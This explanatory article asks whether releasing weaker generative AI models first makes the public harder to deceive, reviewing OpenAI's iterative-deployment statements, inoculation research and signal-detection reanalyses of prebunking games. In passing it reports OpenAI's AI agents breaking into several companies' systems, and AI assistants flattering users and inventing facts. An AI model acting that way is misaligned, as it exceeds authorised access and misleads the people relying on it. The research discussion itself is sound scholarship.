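# Does early exposure to weaker synthetic media build public resilience to stronger AI deception?

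## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that a generative AI model has produced or altered. Some AI developers and researchers argue that companies should release their models gradually, so that people get used to unconvincing synthetic media, which do limited damage, and are harder to deceive by the time convincing examples arrive. The argument resembles the case for vaccination, and psychologists have tested a related idea, inoculation against persuasion, since 1961.

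Suppose people hear cloned voices with flat intonation, misplaced pauses and mispronounced surnames, some in joke clips of politicians and others in a clumsy phone call from a "grandson" who needs money. Two years later, the same people get that call from a near-perfect clone. The claim is that they will handle it better than if it had been the first clone they ever heard. Good clones already exist. OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that its Voice Engine model can imitate a speaker from a single 15-second recording.

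A generator is an AI model that produces synthetic media, and a stronger generator leaves fewer detectable flaws. A deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a real recording or photograph.

"Staged release" is harder to define. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 over nine months, smaller versions before larger ones, and called the process staged release. It published each version's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let other people run the model. Most leading models now stay on their developers' servers, and the term has grown vaguer, as the reference post *Staged release* points out. The term can mean offering a weaker version first, admitting only a few users at first, or switching some features off.

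A weaker version open to everyone exposes the public to weak fakes they could learn from, whereas a full-strength model open to a handful of firms may expose them to none. OpenAI restricted access to Voice Engine. According to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company began showing the model to policymakers in the summer of 2023, used it for ChatGPT's own voices from that September, offered developers six preset voices from November, and let a small set of partners try custom voices in March 2024. Anyone using ChatGPT's voice mode could hear synthetic speech, but they knew they were talking to an AI, and hardly anyone heard the model imitate a person they knew.

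### Who makes the claim

OpenAI has made this claim repeatedly, at first in very general terms. Its 2023 paper *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed deploying less powerful systems first on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. The reason given was that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time" to understand what is happening, experience the downsides for themselves and put regulation in place. OpenAI also said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

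OpenAI applied this thinking to synthetic voices when it announced Voice Engine in March 2024. It previewed the model without releasing it widely, and hoped the preview would show the need to "bolster societal resilience" against ever more convincing generators.

A year later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained why the company expected gradual exposure to work. OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a sudden leap, but now saw a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which could prepare the world for the next. It calls this policy iterative deployment, and one of the stated aims is to "give society time to adapt". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in that post. He said the gradual release of GPT-2 had already followed the same philosophy, according to The Decoder's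 *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. OpenAI's premise of continuity matters for public learning because a weak fake can only prepare people for a strong one if the two have something in common.

The plainest statements of the claim came in October 2025, just after OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated video. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, OpenAI's chief executive said it was important to "give society a taste of what's coming", because the world would very soon face video models that "can deepfake anyone". He told reporters much the same, according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (Field, 2025). He said that rival models without OpenAI's safeguards would soon appear, and that the company could use "this window" to make people understand that video had changed. The only way he knew to soften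 the blow was to "get the world to experience it". In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, described the alternative as "dropping bombshells on the world". OpenAI announced in March 2026, about six months after the launch, that it would close the app (AP, 2026).

OpenAI still holds the idea. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" and that society and technology need time to adjust to each other. He added that this was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted the world to be able to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, so that resilience, among other things, could keep pace. They thereby concede that a public that meets every new level of capability in turn may still fall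 behind.

Some of OpenAI's recent arguments for iterative deployment have little to do with the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its tests had not captured, then restored limited access once it had built new safeguards. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". In November, Altman defended the policy again after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of several companies. According to a New York Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he called such incidents part of a learning process and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. In both cases the company learns about its own models, which can happen without the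 public learning anything about fakes, so neither episode is evidence that exposure makes anyone harder to deceive.

### Detection, persuasion and institutions

Words like "adapt" and "resilience" run together three different claims.

One version of the claim is that individuals learn to detect fakes, so that hearing bad voice clones helps them recognise better ones. Altman's remarks fit this version less well than they seem to. He told the reporters that Sora could produce "almost indistinguishable video in some cases", and people cannot learn to see differences that are not there. They could still learn from such video that video no longer proves much. That might lead them to check a clip's source or context, but it would not help them tell real clips from fake ones by looking.

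Another claim is that early exposure makes individuals harder to persuade. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text and can hold a conversation, may argue someone into a false belief without forging anything or hiding that it is a machine. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, already judged the leading language models about as persuasive as humans. Recognising that an argument came from a machine doesn't protect people if the argument still persuades them. For this claim to hold, people would have to become more resistant to manipulation itself, which is close to what inoculation researchers try to produce. OpenAI lists personalised propaganda among the misuses it worries about, but its case for giving society time to adapt includes no specific argument that exposure to mild propaganda protects people against stronger propaganda.

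The remaining claim is that institutions such as banks, courts, legislatures and platforms change their procedures while the fakes are still poor. Much of what OpenAI asks for is institutional change of this kind. Of the four steps it encouraged alongside Voice Engine, only public education works through what individuals know. The other three were ending the use of voice recognition to access bank accounts, creating policies to protect people's voices, and improving techniques for tracing where a recording came from. In the deepfake section of its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) also asks for provenance signals in AI-generated content, protection of voice and likeness, and rules on deceptive election material.

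An institution can protect people who have learned nothing. Once a bank stops accepting a voice as a password, its customers are safer from that fraud even if none of them can recognize a cloned voice. Conversely, customers who could all recognize clones would not protect a bank that relies on an automatic voice check. Better institutional defenses are therefore not evidence that individuals have become harder to deceive. Bernardi and colleagues draw a comparison with road safety, where pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and not only because pedestrians grew more careful. They classify staged release as a way of controlling how a capability spreads, and treat adaptation as a separate, later response by society that usually takes deliberate effort. The exposure argument is that staged release causes this adaptation.

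### What the individual versions require

For detection or resistance to persuasion to grow out of early exposure, seven things have to be true.

1. People notice the weak fakes. A clone that fools its listener leaves behind the memory of a phone call, and no memory of a clone. Unless somebody later reveals the trick, people can learn only from the fakes that failed to fool them, and those will tend to be the worst ones.

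2. Noticing teaches them something. A person can laugh at a wooden clip of a politician and remember only the joke. A teacher or an experimenter can say which clips were fake and what gave them away. Daily life seldom supplies that correction.

3. They gain discrimination, the ability to tell fake from real, and not merely suspicion. Imagine a woman who receives 100 cloned calls and 100 genuine ones. Before any exposure she rejects 40 of the clones and 10 of the genuine callers. Afterwards she rejects 80 of the clones, which looks like a triumph, but also 43 of the genuine callers. On the standard statistical measure her ability to tell the two apart has hardly moved. What has changed is her response bias, a general tendency to answer "fake" whatever the item is.

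4. The gain lasts. In the voice example it has to survive two years, or else later encounters have to renew it.

5. The gain transfers to stronger generators and to other kinds of manipulation. Much depends here on what people learned. "Listen for the flat intonation" is useless once a generator gets intonation right. "A familiar voice does not prove who is calling, so ring back on a number you know" holds good against any clone, however perfect, though it is no help against a chatbot with a persuasive argument.

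6. It operates when nobody has told people to look. Someone who sits down to a test of deepfake detection is already on guard. Someone whose phone rings at dinner is thinking about dinner, and a caller who claims to be a relative in trouble gives them little time to think about anything else.

7. The gain exceeds the harm. Weak fakes deceive some people, and generators that are open to the public are open to swindlers too. In the a16z interview Altman said he expected "some really bad stuff" to come of AI, and a year later he was arguing that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of the technology's benefits, as reported by Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*. That weighs the harms against everything AI might be good for. The exposure argument has to pass a narrower test, in which the protection that people gain from early fakes outweighs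 the damage those fakes do, including any damage to their trust in genuine evidence.

Apart from the comparison with harm, the conditions behave roughly like factors in a product. Write *n* for the share of people who notice the weak fakes and learn from them, *g* for the improvement in their discrimination, *r* for the fraction that remains when the strong fakes arrive, *t* for the fraction that transfers and *u* for the fraction that operates without a prompt. The average benefit across the public is then about

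*B* = *n* × *g* × *r* × *t* × *u*.

If learners start out 12 percentage points more accurate, with no change in their bias, and each of the other four factors is one half, the public ends up three quarters of a percentage point more accurate. These numbers are invented, and the factors are surely not independent, since people who pay close attention to a fake probably also remember it longer. Still, the overall gain can be very small even when the result at every step is respectable, and there is no gain if any factor is zero.

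A defender of gradual release can reasonably reply that exposure is repeated. Each new generator brings another round of fakes, so people have less time to forget what they learned, and it has to carry over a smaller gap than the one between the first crude clones and the perfect ones. Even a small average gain might also be worth having across a billion people. But this reply works only if people learn something from every round, and the fakes in later rounds are, by assumption, harder to notice.

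No experiment tests the whole chain. Researchers would have to find people who had never heard a cloned voice, expose a random half of them to crude clones, and wait two years. They would then have to phone everyone without warning, mixing clones from a newer generator with genuine callers, and count how often people trusted a clone or rejected a genuine caller. By now, finding enough people with no previous exposure would be close to impossible. Each link therefore has to be assessed separately, using studies that were mostly designed to answer other questions, and strong evidence for one link cannot make up for missing evidence on another. For example, if a course doubles people's accuracy on the day they take it, that result doesn't establish how well they will do months later against a newer generator.

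## How does psychological inoculation work, and does seeing a fake count as a dose?

Psychological inoculation means building resistance to persuasion by warning people and showing them a weakened attack together with its refutation. The theory started from beliefs that nobody disputes. The psychologist McGuire, who devised it, argued in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961) that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard an argument against yearly medical check-ups will therefore be very sure that they are a good idea but unprepared to defend that belief. McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy until the first infection.

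Inoculation first has to alarm people a little about a belief they have never had to defend. Researchers call this "threat", meaning the recognition that one's own belief is open to attack. An explicit warning can produce it, and so can the surprise of meeting a counterargument. McGuire thought that without threat, people find a defence of their belief obvious and don't bother to take it in. But alarm alone leaves them with nothing to say when the attack comes, so the treatment also gives them the attacker's arguments along with answers. Working through the answers gives them practice in defending the belief.

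In an essay of about 600 words defending yearly check-ups, McGuire mentioned two objections, one of them that the practice would swamp medical facilities, and refuted both in detail. A later essay of the same length attacked check-ups with the same two objections, now backed with facts or what looked like facts. "Weakened" therefore describes how people meet the objections, which are the same in both essays but come with answers in the first.

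### The 1961 experiment

McGuire and Papageorgis published the first test of the theory in 1961. They needed beliefs that people had almost never heard challenged, and chose health advice such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. About three quarters of the students they asked about this advice agreed with it as strongly as the scale allowed. The experiment had two sessions, two days apart, and the researchers told students it was a test of analytical thinking. In the first session, students worked either on supportive material, which gave reasons for the belief and mentioned no objections, or on refutational material, which raised objections and answered them. In the second, they read a strong attack on the belief that used those same objections, then rated their belief on a 15-point scale.

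Vinson (1978) reports in *Resistance to Persuasion* that belief averaged 12.62 without an attack and 6.64 after an attack with no preparation. When people had read supportive arguments beforehand, belief still fell to 7.39, which was not significantly better than no preparation. When they had read objections and refutations of them beforehand, it fell only to about 10.3, so the refutations prevented roughly three fifths of the drop.

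Without an attack, the supportive material looked like the better treatment. Students who had worked on it rated their belief at about 14.3, against 13.9 for those who had worked on the refutations. Choosing a treatment by how sure people felt afterwards would therefore have meant choosing the one that protected them less against an attack. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 679 Dutch students. Each student received only one kind of treatment, because the original had given each student different treatments for different beliefs, which made the effects hard to separate. The beliefs were that antibiotics have been of great benefit and that it is important to invest in education. An attack two to seven days later lowered belief by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those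 who had read supportive essays, and 2.22 among those with no preparation. The original pattern held, but this time refutation prevented only a little over a third of the drop. On antibiotics alone, the inoculated students did not do significantly better than the unprepared ones.

Beliefs that nobody questions are also getting harder to find. Fransen and colleagues had to exclude 188 students who were not convinced enough of one belief or the other at the start. This matters because the advantage of refutation may depend on people not knowing that their belief has critics. Vinson describes a 1970s experiment in which Pryor and Steinfatt used beliefs that students held strongly but no longer took for granted. Supportive essays protected those beliefs as well as refutations did. His explanation is that people who know a belief has critics already have a motive to defend it. Many people now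 know that deepfakes exist. If the same reasoning applies to them, they may already be alarmed enough and mainly lack the answers.

### Motivation or memory

There are two main explanations of why inoculation protects people, and they have different implications for early exposure.

The older explanation is motivation: a threatened person pays attention and keeps looking for arguments after the experimenter has finished. Some of the early results fit this well. When McGuire and Papageorgis warned students that an attack was coming, average belief after the attack was 11.67, against 10.93 without the warning. According to Vinson, the whole advantage came from students who had received supportive material, which contained nothing alarming. McGuire also found that refuting one set of objections protected people better against a different set after two days than it did immediately, as one would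 expect if they had used the time to find their own arguments.

The other explanation is that the protection depends on memory and fades as people forget what they learned. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* combines the two explanations in a "memory-motivation model" and examines it across five studies and three interventions.

If inoculation works mainly by motivating people, a scare from a cloned voice might help someone even if nobody explains it, because they will go and find out how to protect themselves. But if it works mainly through memory, people need to have learned something worth remembering, and an unexplained fake teaches them very little.

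### Techniques, and the *Bad News* game

Each of McGuire's treatments protected one belief. Much recent work is on prebunking, which means warning about or refuting misinformation before people meet it. This work often covers manipulation techniques, such as emotional language or the impersonation of experts, because nobody can write refutations in advance for every false story. But Fransen and colleagues think it no longer does what McGuire's method did, which was to strengthen a belief people already held. Teaching techniques helps people recognise manipulation, but they may still be influenced by a message they recognise as misleading.

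Inoculation can be passive, where people read a ready-made refutation, or active, where they produce something themselves. In 1961 the passive form worked better. After the attack, students who had read refutations averaged about 11.3 and those who had to write their own averaged about 9.3, presumably because their own answers weren't as good. McGuire later found that the active form worked better when the attack used objections that the treatment had not covered.

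*Bad News*, a free browser game described in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020), is both active and technique-based. The player acts as a fake news creator on a simulated social network and learns six common techniques over six levels, earning a badge for each. In a version the researchers adapted for the pandemic, players invent and spread a conspiracy theory about the virus, then see the harm it does in simulated users' replies.

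The researchers call this exposure to "weakened doses" of the techniques. The doses are weak even if the conspiracy theory is convincing, because players know they have just made it up, the followers they deceive aren't real, and the game has taught them the trick they are using. The same story would be at full strength on a real network, in front of people who knew none of this.

Most encounters with synthetic media don't closely resemble inoculation, but making fakes with a generator comes closer than only watching them. If someone clones her own voice, plays it to her brother and then tells him it was a clone, both of them get something close to the treatment.

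### Three encounters with a fake

The table applies McGuire's ingredients to three ways in which a person might come across synthetic media.

| Encounter | Threat | Refutation | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake that somebody exposes and explains | Yes, especially if it was convincing | Yes | Some, if people judge it before they hear the answer |
| A fake that nobody recognises | None | None | None |
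| A labelled AI clip watched for fun | Usually little | Seldom | Little, since the label gives the answer away |

An exposed fake counts as a dose only if the explanation helps people deal with later fakes. Telling someone that a caller's voice was cloned corrects their mistake but doesn't prepare them for the next call. To refute the fake in McGuire's sense, someone also has to explain what could have given it away, or what to do when a fake has no detectable signs.

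People who see a fake without recognising it are exposed to the attack itself, like the students who read the 1961 attack without preparation and ended up six points lower. The fake can also do harm later, because people tend to judge a claim as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar claim is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Van der Linden and colleagues treat it as known that repeated exposure increases belief in fake news, so polls from early in the pandemic worried them. In Britain, 46 percent of people reported coming across false stories about the coronavirus, and about two thirds of those people said they saw them daily. Fransen and colleagues likewise suspect that repeated attacks would do more damage than the single one they tested.

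The illusory truth effect concerns claims, so it gives no reason to think that hearing cloned voices makes people worse at recognising them. It matters more for fakes whose claims others will repeat, such as a clip of a minister announcing that a bank is about to fail, than for a call from a "son" in trouble. People who half-watched the minister's clip may find the story familiar when a better fake repeats it, so early exposure could make them more likely to believe it.

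It is hardest to judge whether a labelled clip counts as a dose. People scrolling through an app like Sora know the clips are fake, so they have nothing to refute. They may still come away thinking "someone could do that to me", which is a kind of forewarning, and forewarning did help in the early experiments. It presumably helps more when the clip is convincing. A ridiculous clip might reassure people that fakes are easy to spot. Vinson reports that when Anderson and McGuire reassured students about a belief before giving them supportive material, the material protected them less. He attributes this to overconfidence. Health advice is very different from deepfakes, but McGuire designed his treatment to counter this same overconfidence.

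### A weakened argument and a weak generator

Much of the appeal of the vaccination comparison comes from two meanings of "weak". A generator is weak if its output has flaws, whereas an attack is weakened, in McGuire's sense, if people can easily answer it or are given the answer along with it. A fraud team that plays customers a flawless voice clone and tells them to hang up and ring back is using a strong generator to deliver a weakened attack. If a scammer uses a crackling clone to get £2,000 from a hurried grandfather, the attack is at full strength even though the generator is weak.

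Inoculation theory gives no particular reason to show people the output of weak generators first. A trainer could start with the best fakes available, which might work better because a convincing demonstration is more alarming than a poor one.

The worst fakes probably do provide their own refutation, as a defender of early exposure could argue. A listener who hears a flat, metallic voice realises that it is a machine without needing an explanation. But that refutation applies only to the metallic voice, and may not transfer to a stronger generator.

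McGuire tested something similar with arguments. The 168 students in his follow-up study read everything in a single two-hour session. Belief averaged 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. Among students who had read refutations, it averaged 12.16 after an attack using the objections they had seen refuted, but 9.96 after one using new objections, about the same as with no defence. When students read supportive essays as well as refutations, belief averaged about 11.25 after new objections, although supportive essays alone had given no significant protection. The general reasons in those essays became useful once something had shaken the students' confidence in the belief.

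For a cloned voice, the equivalent of those general reasons would be advice that doesn't depend on spotting a particular flaw, such as calling the person back. Hearing a crude clone might shake someone's confidence enough to make them listen to such advice, but they would have to get the advice from somewhere else.

McGuire wanted people to hold on to true beliefs, so the analogy also fits voice cloning imperfectly. Swindlers who clone voices depend on a belief that people have never examined, "I know my son's voice when I hear it". Good preparation has to weaken that belief and replace it with a habit of checking.

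### Learning by being fooled

Some teachers think that being fooled is the essential part of inoculation. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues this about AI assistants, which can distort people's beliefs and decisions by flattering them or confidently inventing facts. He accepts that inoculation usually protects an existing attitude, while he is trying to build a new skill, judging when to trust an AI system. He proposes that learners start out enthusiastic, become disillusioned when a failure has consequences for them, and only then learn to trust the system for some tasks and check it on others. In his view, instruction can't replace the disillusionment. He likens telling students that AI systems make things up to McGuire's supportive material, and expects a student who has fallen for an invented fact to be harder to fool than one who has only heard that it happens.

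He gives two examples from an online programming course with 57 students. One student let an AI system design the whole structure of a program, which silently produced wrong results in a live demonstration. The student called the experience "humiliating" and afterwards designed the structure without AI, leaving only individual functions to it. Another student asked an AI for feedback on a statistical method and got lavish praise. After a classmate spotted a basic error in the method, the student began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was any good.

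These lessons plausibly stuck, and a lecture might not have had the same effect. But both students found out that they had been wrong, one from a public failure and the other from a classmate, so they belong in the first row of the table. If nobody had noticed the error in the method, the second student would have come away believing that the AI was good at judging statistics.

The 1961 results also don't favour experience over instruction as clearly as Komissarov supposes. McGuire's supportive material gave reasons for a belief and left out the objections, whereas a warning that AI systems invent facts is closer to a forewarning. The best-protected students in 1961 had read an essay rather than been fooled by something.

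Komissarov describes the idea as untested. His course had no control group, and he admits that he may have selectively noticed cases that fitted his theory. He proposes a randomised trial comparing inoculation with plain instruction and with no teaching, then looking at people's actual decisions about AI some time later. To test the argument for early exposure, the trial would also need a fourth group that is fooled by the AI and not told about it.

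## Does inoculation sharpen judgement or only raise suspicion?

Deliberate inoculation is about the most favourable case for the exposure argument. Researchers choose the examples, warn participants, explain the tricks and then test the participants, often within minutes and on the same kind of material. If carefully designed training improves people's judgement only a little, chance encounters with weak fakes will probably improve it less.

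Several early studies of inoculation games such as *Bad News* mainly measured how much less people believed false headlines after playing. Belief did fall, but it would also have fallen if players had become suspicious of every headline.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates discrimination, the ability to tell a signal from noise, from response bias, the tendency to report a signal whether or not there is one. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who calls every blip an aircraft will never miss one, even if he is bad at telling aircraft from other blips.

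The theory supposes that every item gives a person some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the bell curves for real and fake items overlap. The person says "fake" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the curves, and response bias depends on where the person puts the threshold.

Two numbers are enough to estimate both. Let *H* be the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and *F* the share of real items that the same person calls fake. Then

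*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *d′* is discrimination and *c* is response bias. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So *z* of 50% is 0, *z* of 84% is about 1 and *z* of 16% is about −1. A *d′* of 0 means that the person is guessing. A positive *c* means that they are reluctant to say "fake", and a negative *c* that they say it readily.

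Suppose a man labels 60% of fakes and 20% of real items as fake. His *d′* is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1, and his *c* is 0.29. After a course on misinformation he catches 75% of fakes, which could look like a success, but he also rejects 35% of real items. His *d′* is 0.67 + 0.39, still about 1.1, while his *c* has dropped to −0.14. He has become more suspicious but no better at telling fake from real. If half the items he sees are fake, he gets 70% right both before and after the course.

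Outside a laboratory, far fewer than half of the items people see are likely to be fake. If 20 in 1,000 are fake, someone who takes the course will catch three more fakes but also reject 147 more real items.

The catch rate can rise by more than the false alarm rate without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a trusting woman calls 17% of fakes and 2% of real items fake, and a scare then moves her to 43% and 10%. She catches 26 points more of the fakes and wrongly rejects only 8 points more of the real items, but her *d′*, which measures how well she tells the two apart, is 1.1 both times, so she has only lowered her threshold for calling something fake. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that inoculation researchers had made this mistake when they took a large fall in belief in false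 headlines and a small fall for true ones as a sign of better judgement.

In most of these studies, people rate headlines from 1 to 7 instead of calling them "true" or "fake". Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore treated each point on the scale as a threshold, plotted hits against false alarms at each one, and measured the area under the curve. The area is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

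### What 42 studies found

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by *d* = 0.36 and raised the credibility of real information by *d* = 0.20. This *d* is an effect size, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and is a different measure from *d′*. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

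The rise for real information is evidence against the idea that inoculation only breeds suspicion, because suspicious people would have rated real information lower. But the studies varied enormously, and the effect on real information was stronger in those about climate change. An inoculation on that topic may tell people how far climate scientists agree and then ask whether they believe it. That can protect a true belief, as McGuire's refutations did, without helping people judge an unfamiliar claim. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) also points out that Lu and colleagues' own figures show mostly lower belief in real news among the studies covered by both meta-analyses.

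Only 12 of the 42 studies reported discernment, the gap between ratings of real and false information. Inoculation widened this gap by 0.20, but because the figure is a difference between averages, it may include some change in bias. For health misinformation, the gain was 0.06 and not statistically significant, but only two studies measured it.

Lu and colleagues found no clear effect on people's willingness to share misinformation. It fell by 0.35 on average, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 0.79 to a slight increase. Much of this uncertainty seems to come from one unusual study, because leaving out a single study could shrink the estimated reduction to 0.12 and make it clearly different from zero. The other results on sharing were small but statistically significant. People's willingness to share real information rose by 0.09, and the gap between their willingness to share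 real and false information widened by 0.18.

### The dispute over the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies of games designed to counter fake news and found five papers, out of 41 candidates, that had the data they needed. Four were about *Bad News*, and one was about *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. In one of the five papers, the researchers collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of the main analysis, and in another they didn't report them at all.

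When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled the results, people who had played the games improved their discrimination by *d* = 0.17, while control groups, who had played *Tetris* or nothing, improved by 0.09. The difference of 0.08 was far from significant. The groups did differ significantly in response bias, with players moving towards calling headlines false by 0.57 and control groups by 0.16.

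In the largest of the original studies, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, players did get better at telling true headlines from false ones, but the critics attribute this to the choice of headlines. The study used only two true headlines, both from major news events, and players were already nearly certain they were true before the game. The researchers invented the three false headlines, which were more ambiguous. A player who became more suspicious of anything doubtful would have rated the false headlines as less reliable without changing their ratings of the true ones.

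The title of the reanalysis claims more than its data support. With so few control groups, the margin of error around that 0.08 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which includes the gain of 0.20 that Lu and colleagues found. The evidence for added suspicion was much stronger than the evidence against any improvement.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) soon reported similar results. Four teams of psychology students each repeated one of the original experiments with more true tweets. All four confirmed that playing *Bad News* reduced belief in false tweets, but found that it also reduced belief in true ones by as much or almost as much.

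The choice of measure could reverse a conclusion. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) reported in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that truth discernment improved significantly after people played *Bad News*. For the first of that paper's two experiments, with 1,216 players, Seabrooke and colleagues list signal detection results that show a gain of 0.02 in discrimination and a shift of 0.37 in bias.

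Inoculation researchers responded with new experiments. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added a short exercise to the end of *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*, a similar game where players stir up trouble in a peaceful town. In *Harmony Square*, players judged five headlines and learned after each one whether they were right and why. Players who called a real headline misleading saw a warning against being too sceptical.

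Without the exercise, their results were similar to the critics'. After *Harmony Square*, players rated false headlines 0.38 points lower on the seven-point scale and real ones 0.36 points lower, so discernment barely changed. With the exercise, ratings of false headlines fell by only 0.19 points while ratings of real ones rose by 0.77, so most of the improvement came from people learning to trust real news.

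Measured by the simple difference between ratings, the gains with feedback ranged from 0.27 to 0.57 across four experiments. When Leder and colleagues used their critics' analysis, the gains fell to between 0.06 and 0.39, and one of the four was not significant. They had collected data with and without feedback in different months, so players were not randomly assigned to the versions of the games. But in an earlier experiment they did randomly assign 321 people, and a week later those who had received feedback after *Bad News* rated real headlines as more reliable than those who had only played the game did.

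None of these experiments gave people the feedback without the game, so practice with corrections may have produced the benefit, with the weakened dose of misinformation adding little. This matters for early exposure because someone who wrongly hangs up on a real caller may never find out, and correcting this kind of mistake helped players most.

Leder and colleagues also thought their critics exaggerated the harm, because people who rate a true headline 6.5 out of 7 before a game and 6 afterwards still believe it. This is a reasonable point about news, but it is less reassuring about a phone call from a relative who needs help. There, people have to decide whether to believe the caller, and if they are slightly quicker to suspect a fake, they will turn away some real relatives.

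In October 2025, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues published a larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discrimination consistently, and neither increased response bias. The improvement in discrimination needn't contradict the 2023 reanalysis, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled eight treatment experiments and could easily have missed a small gain. The finding on bias is harder to reconcile with theirs, since they found that games clearly shifted it.

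Stafford considers the new reanalysis strong and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. His reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own extended group. If their false headlines shared some obvious, unrealistic sign that they were false, people could learn to spot that sign, and all 33 experiments would repeat the flaw. He has no evidence that this happened, but the shared materials and methods make the number of experiments less reassuring.

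Two months later Seabrooke and colleagues published a new experiment. One earlier study, from India, had stood out to them, with a gain in discrimination of 0.45 among 1,002 people. Everyone in that study had seen one set of headlines before playing *Bad News* and another set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier to judge. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order for about half of them. Discrimination fell by 0.04, indistinguishable from no change. Bias didn't change significantly either, so the new experiment didn't support the critics' other claim.

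They had recruited enough people to detect a gain of 0.30, but they would probably have missed a true gain of 0.1. They also used only two true headlines in each test, a practice they criticise.

The table gives the main signal detection results as effect sizes. The pooled result compares players with control groups, and the other rows compare people's results on the same test before and after they played. A positive number in the last column means people called more headlines false, regardless of whether the headlines were true.

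| Source | Treatment | Change in discrimination | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, pooled | 0.08, not significant | 0.41 |
| Leder and colleagues | *Bad News*, no feedback | −0.05, not significant | 0.35 |
| Leder and colleagues | *Bad News* with feedback, same experiment | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Leder and colleagues | *Bad News* with feedback, later experiment | 0.19 | −0.10 |
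| Leder and colleagues | *Harmony Square* with feedback | 0.39 | Lower than without feedback |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | *Bad News*, no feedback | −0.04, not significant | 0.10, not significant |

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest some reasons why *Bad News* by itself does so little. The game trains people to spot misinformation and hardly mentions what reliable news looks like. The signs it teaches also appear in reliable news, since reputable newspapers can be polarising. And people may judge headlines largely by intuition, which explicit rules don't improve.

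### Videos, warnings and climate messages

Videos can reach people who would not choose to play a game. One team made five short videos about manipulation techniques, including emotional language, using silly, non-political examples they had invented. They tested the videos in experiments with 5,416 Americans and then in a field study on YouTube. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) report that the videos made YouTube users better at recognising the techniques. Google has since shown such videos to millions of people.

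This evidence is valuable because people watched on an ordinary platform. However, recognising a technique is a narrower skill than telling true from false, since a charity's honest appeal after an earthquake may use very emotional language and a false claim may use none. According to van der Linden and colleagues, few other field studies exist, and none has tested whether people go on to share less misinformation.

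Biddlestone, a psychologist at the University of Kent, led an experiment with 1,583 people that tested three newer videos, on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. All three helped people detect manipulative posts, and none made them more suspicious of ordinary ones. But only the polarisation video improved people's ability to tell the two apart, perhaps because the gains from the other two videos were too small to show up on this stricter measure.

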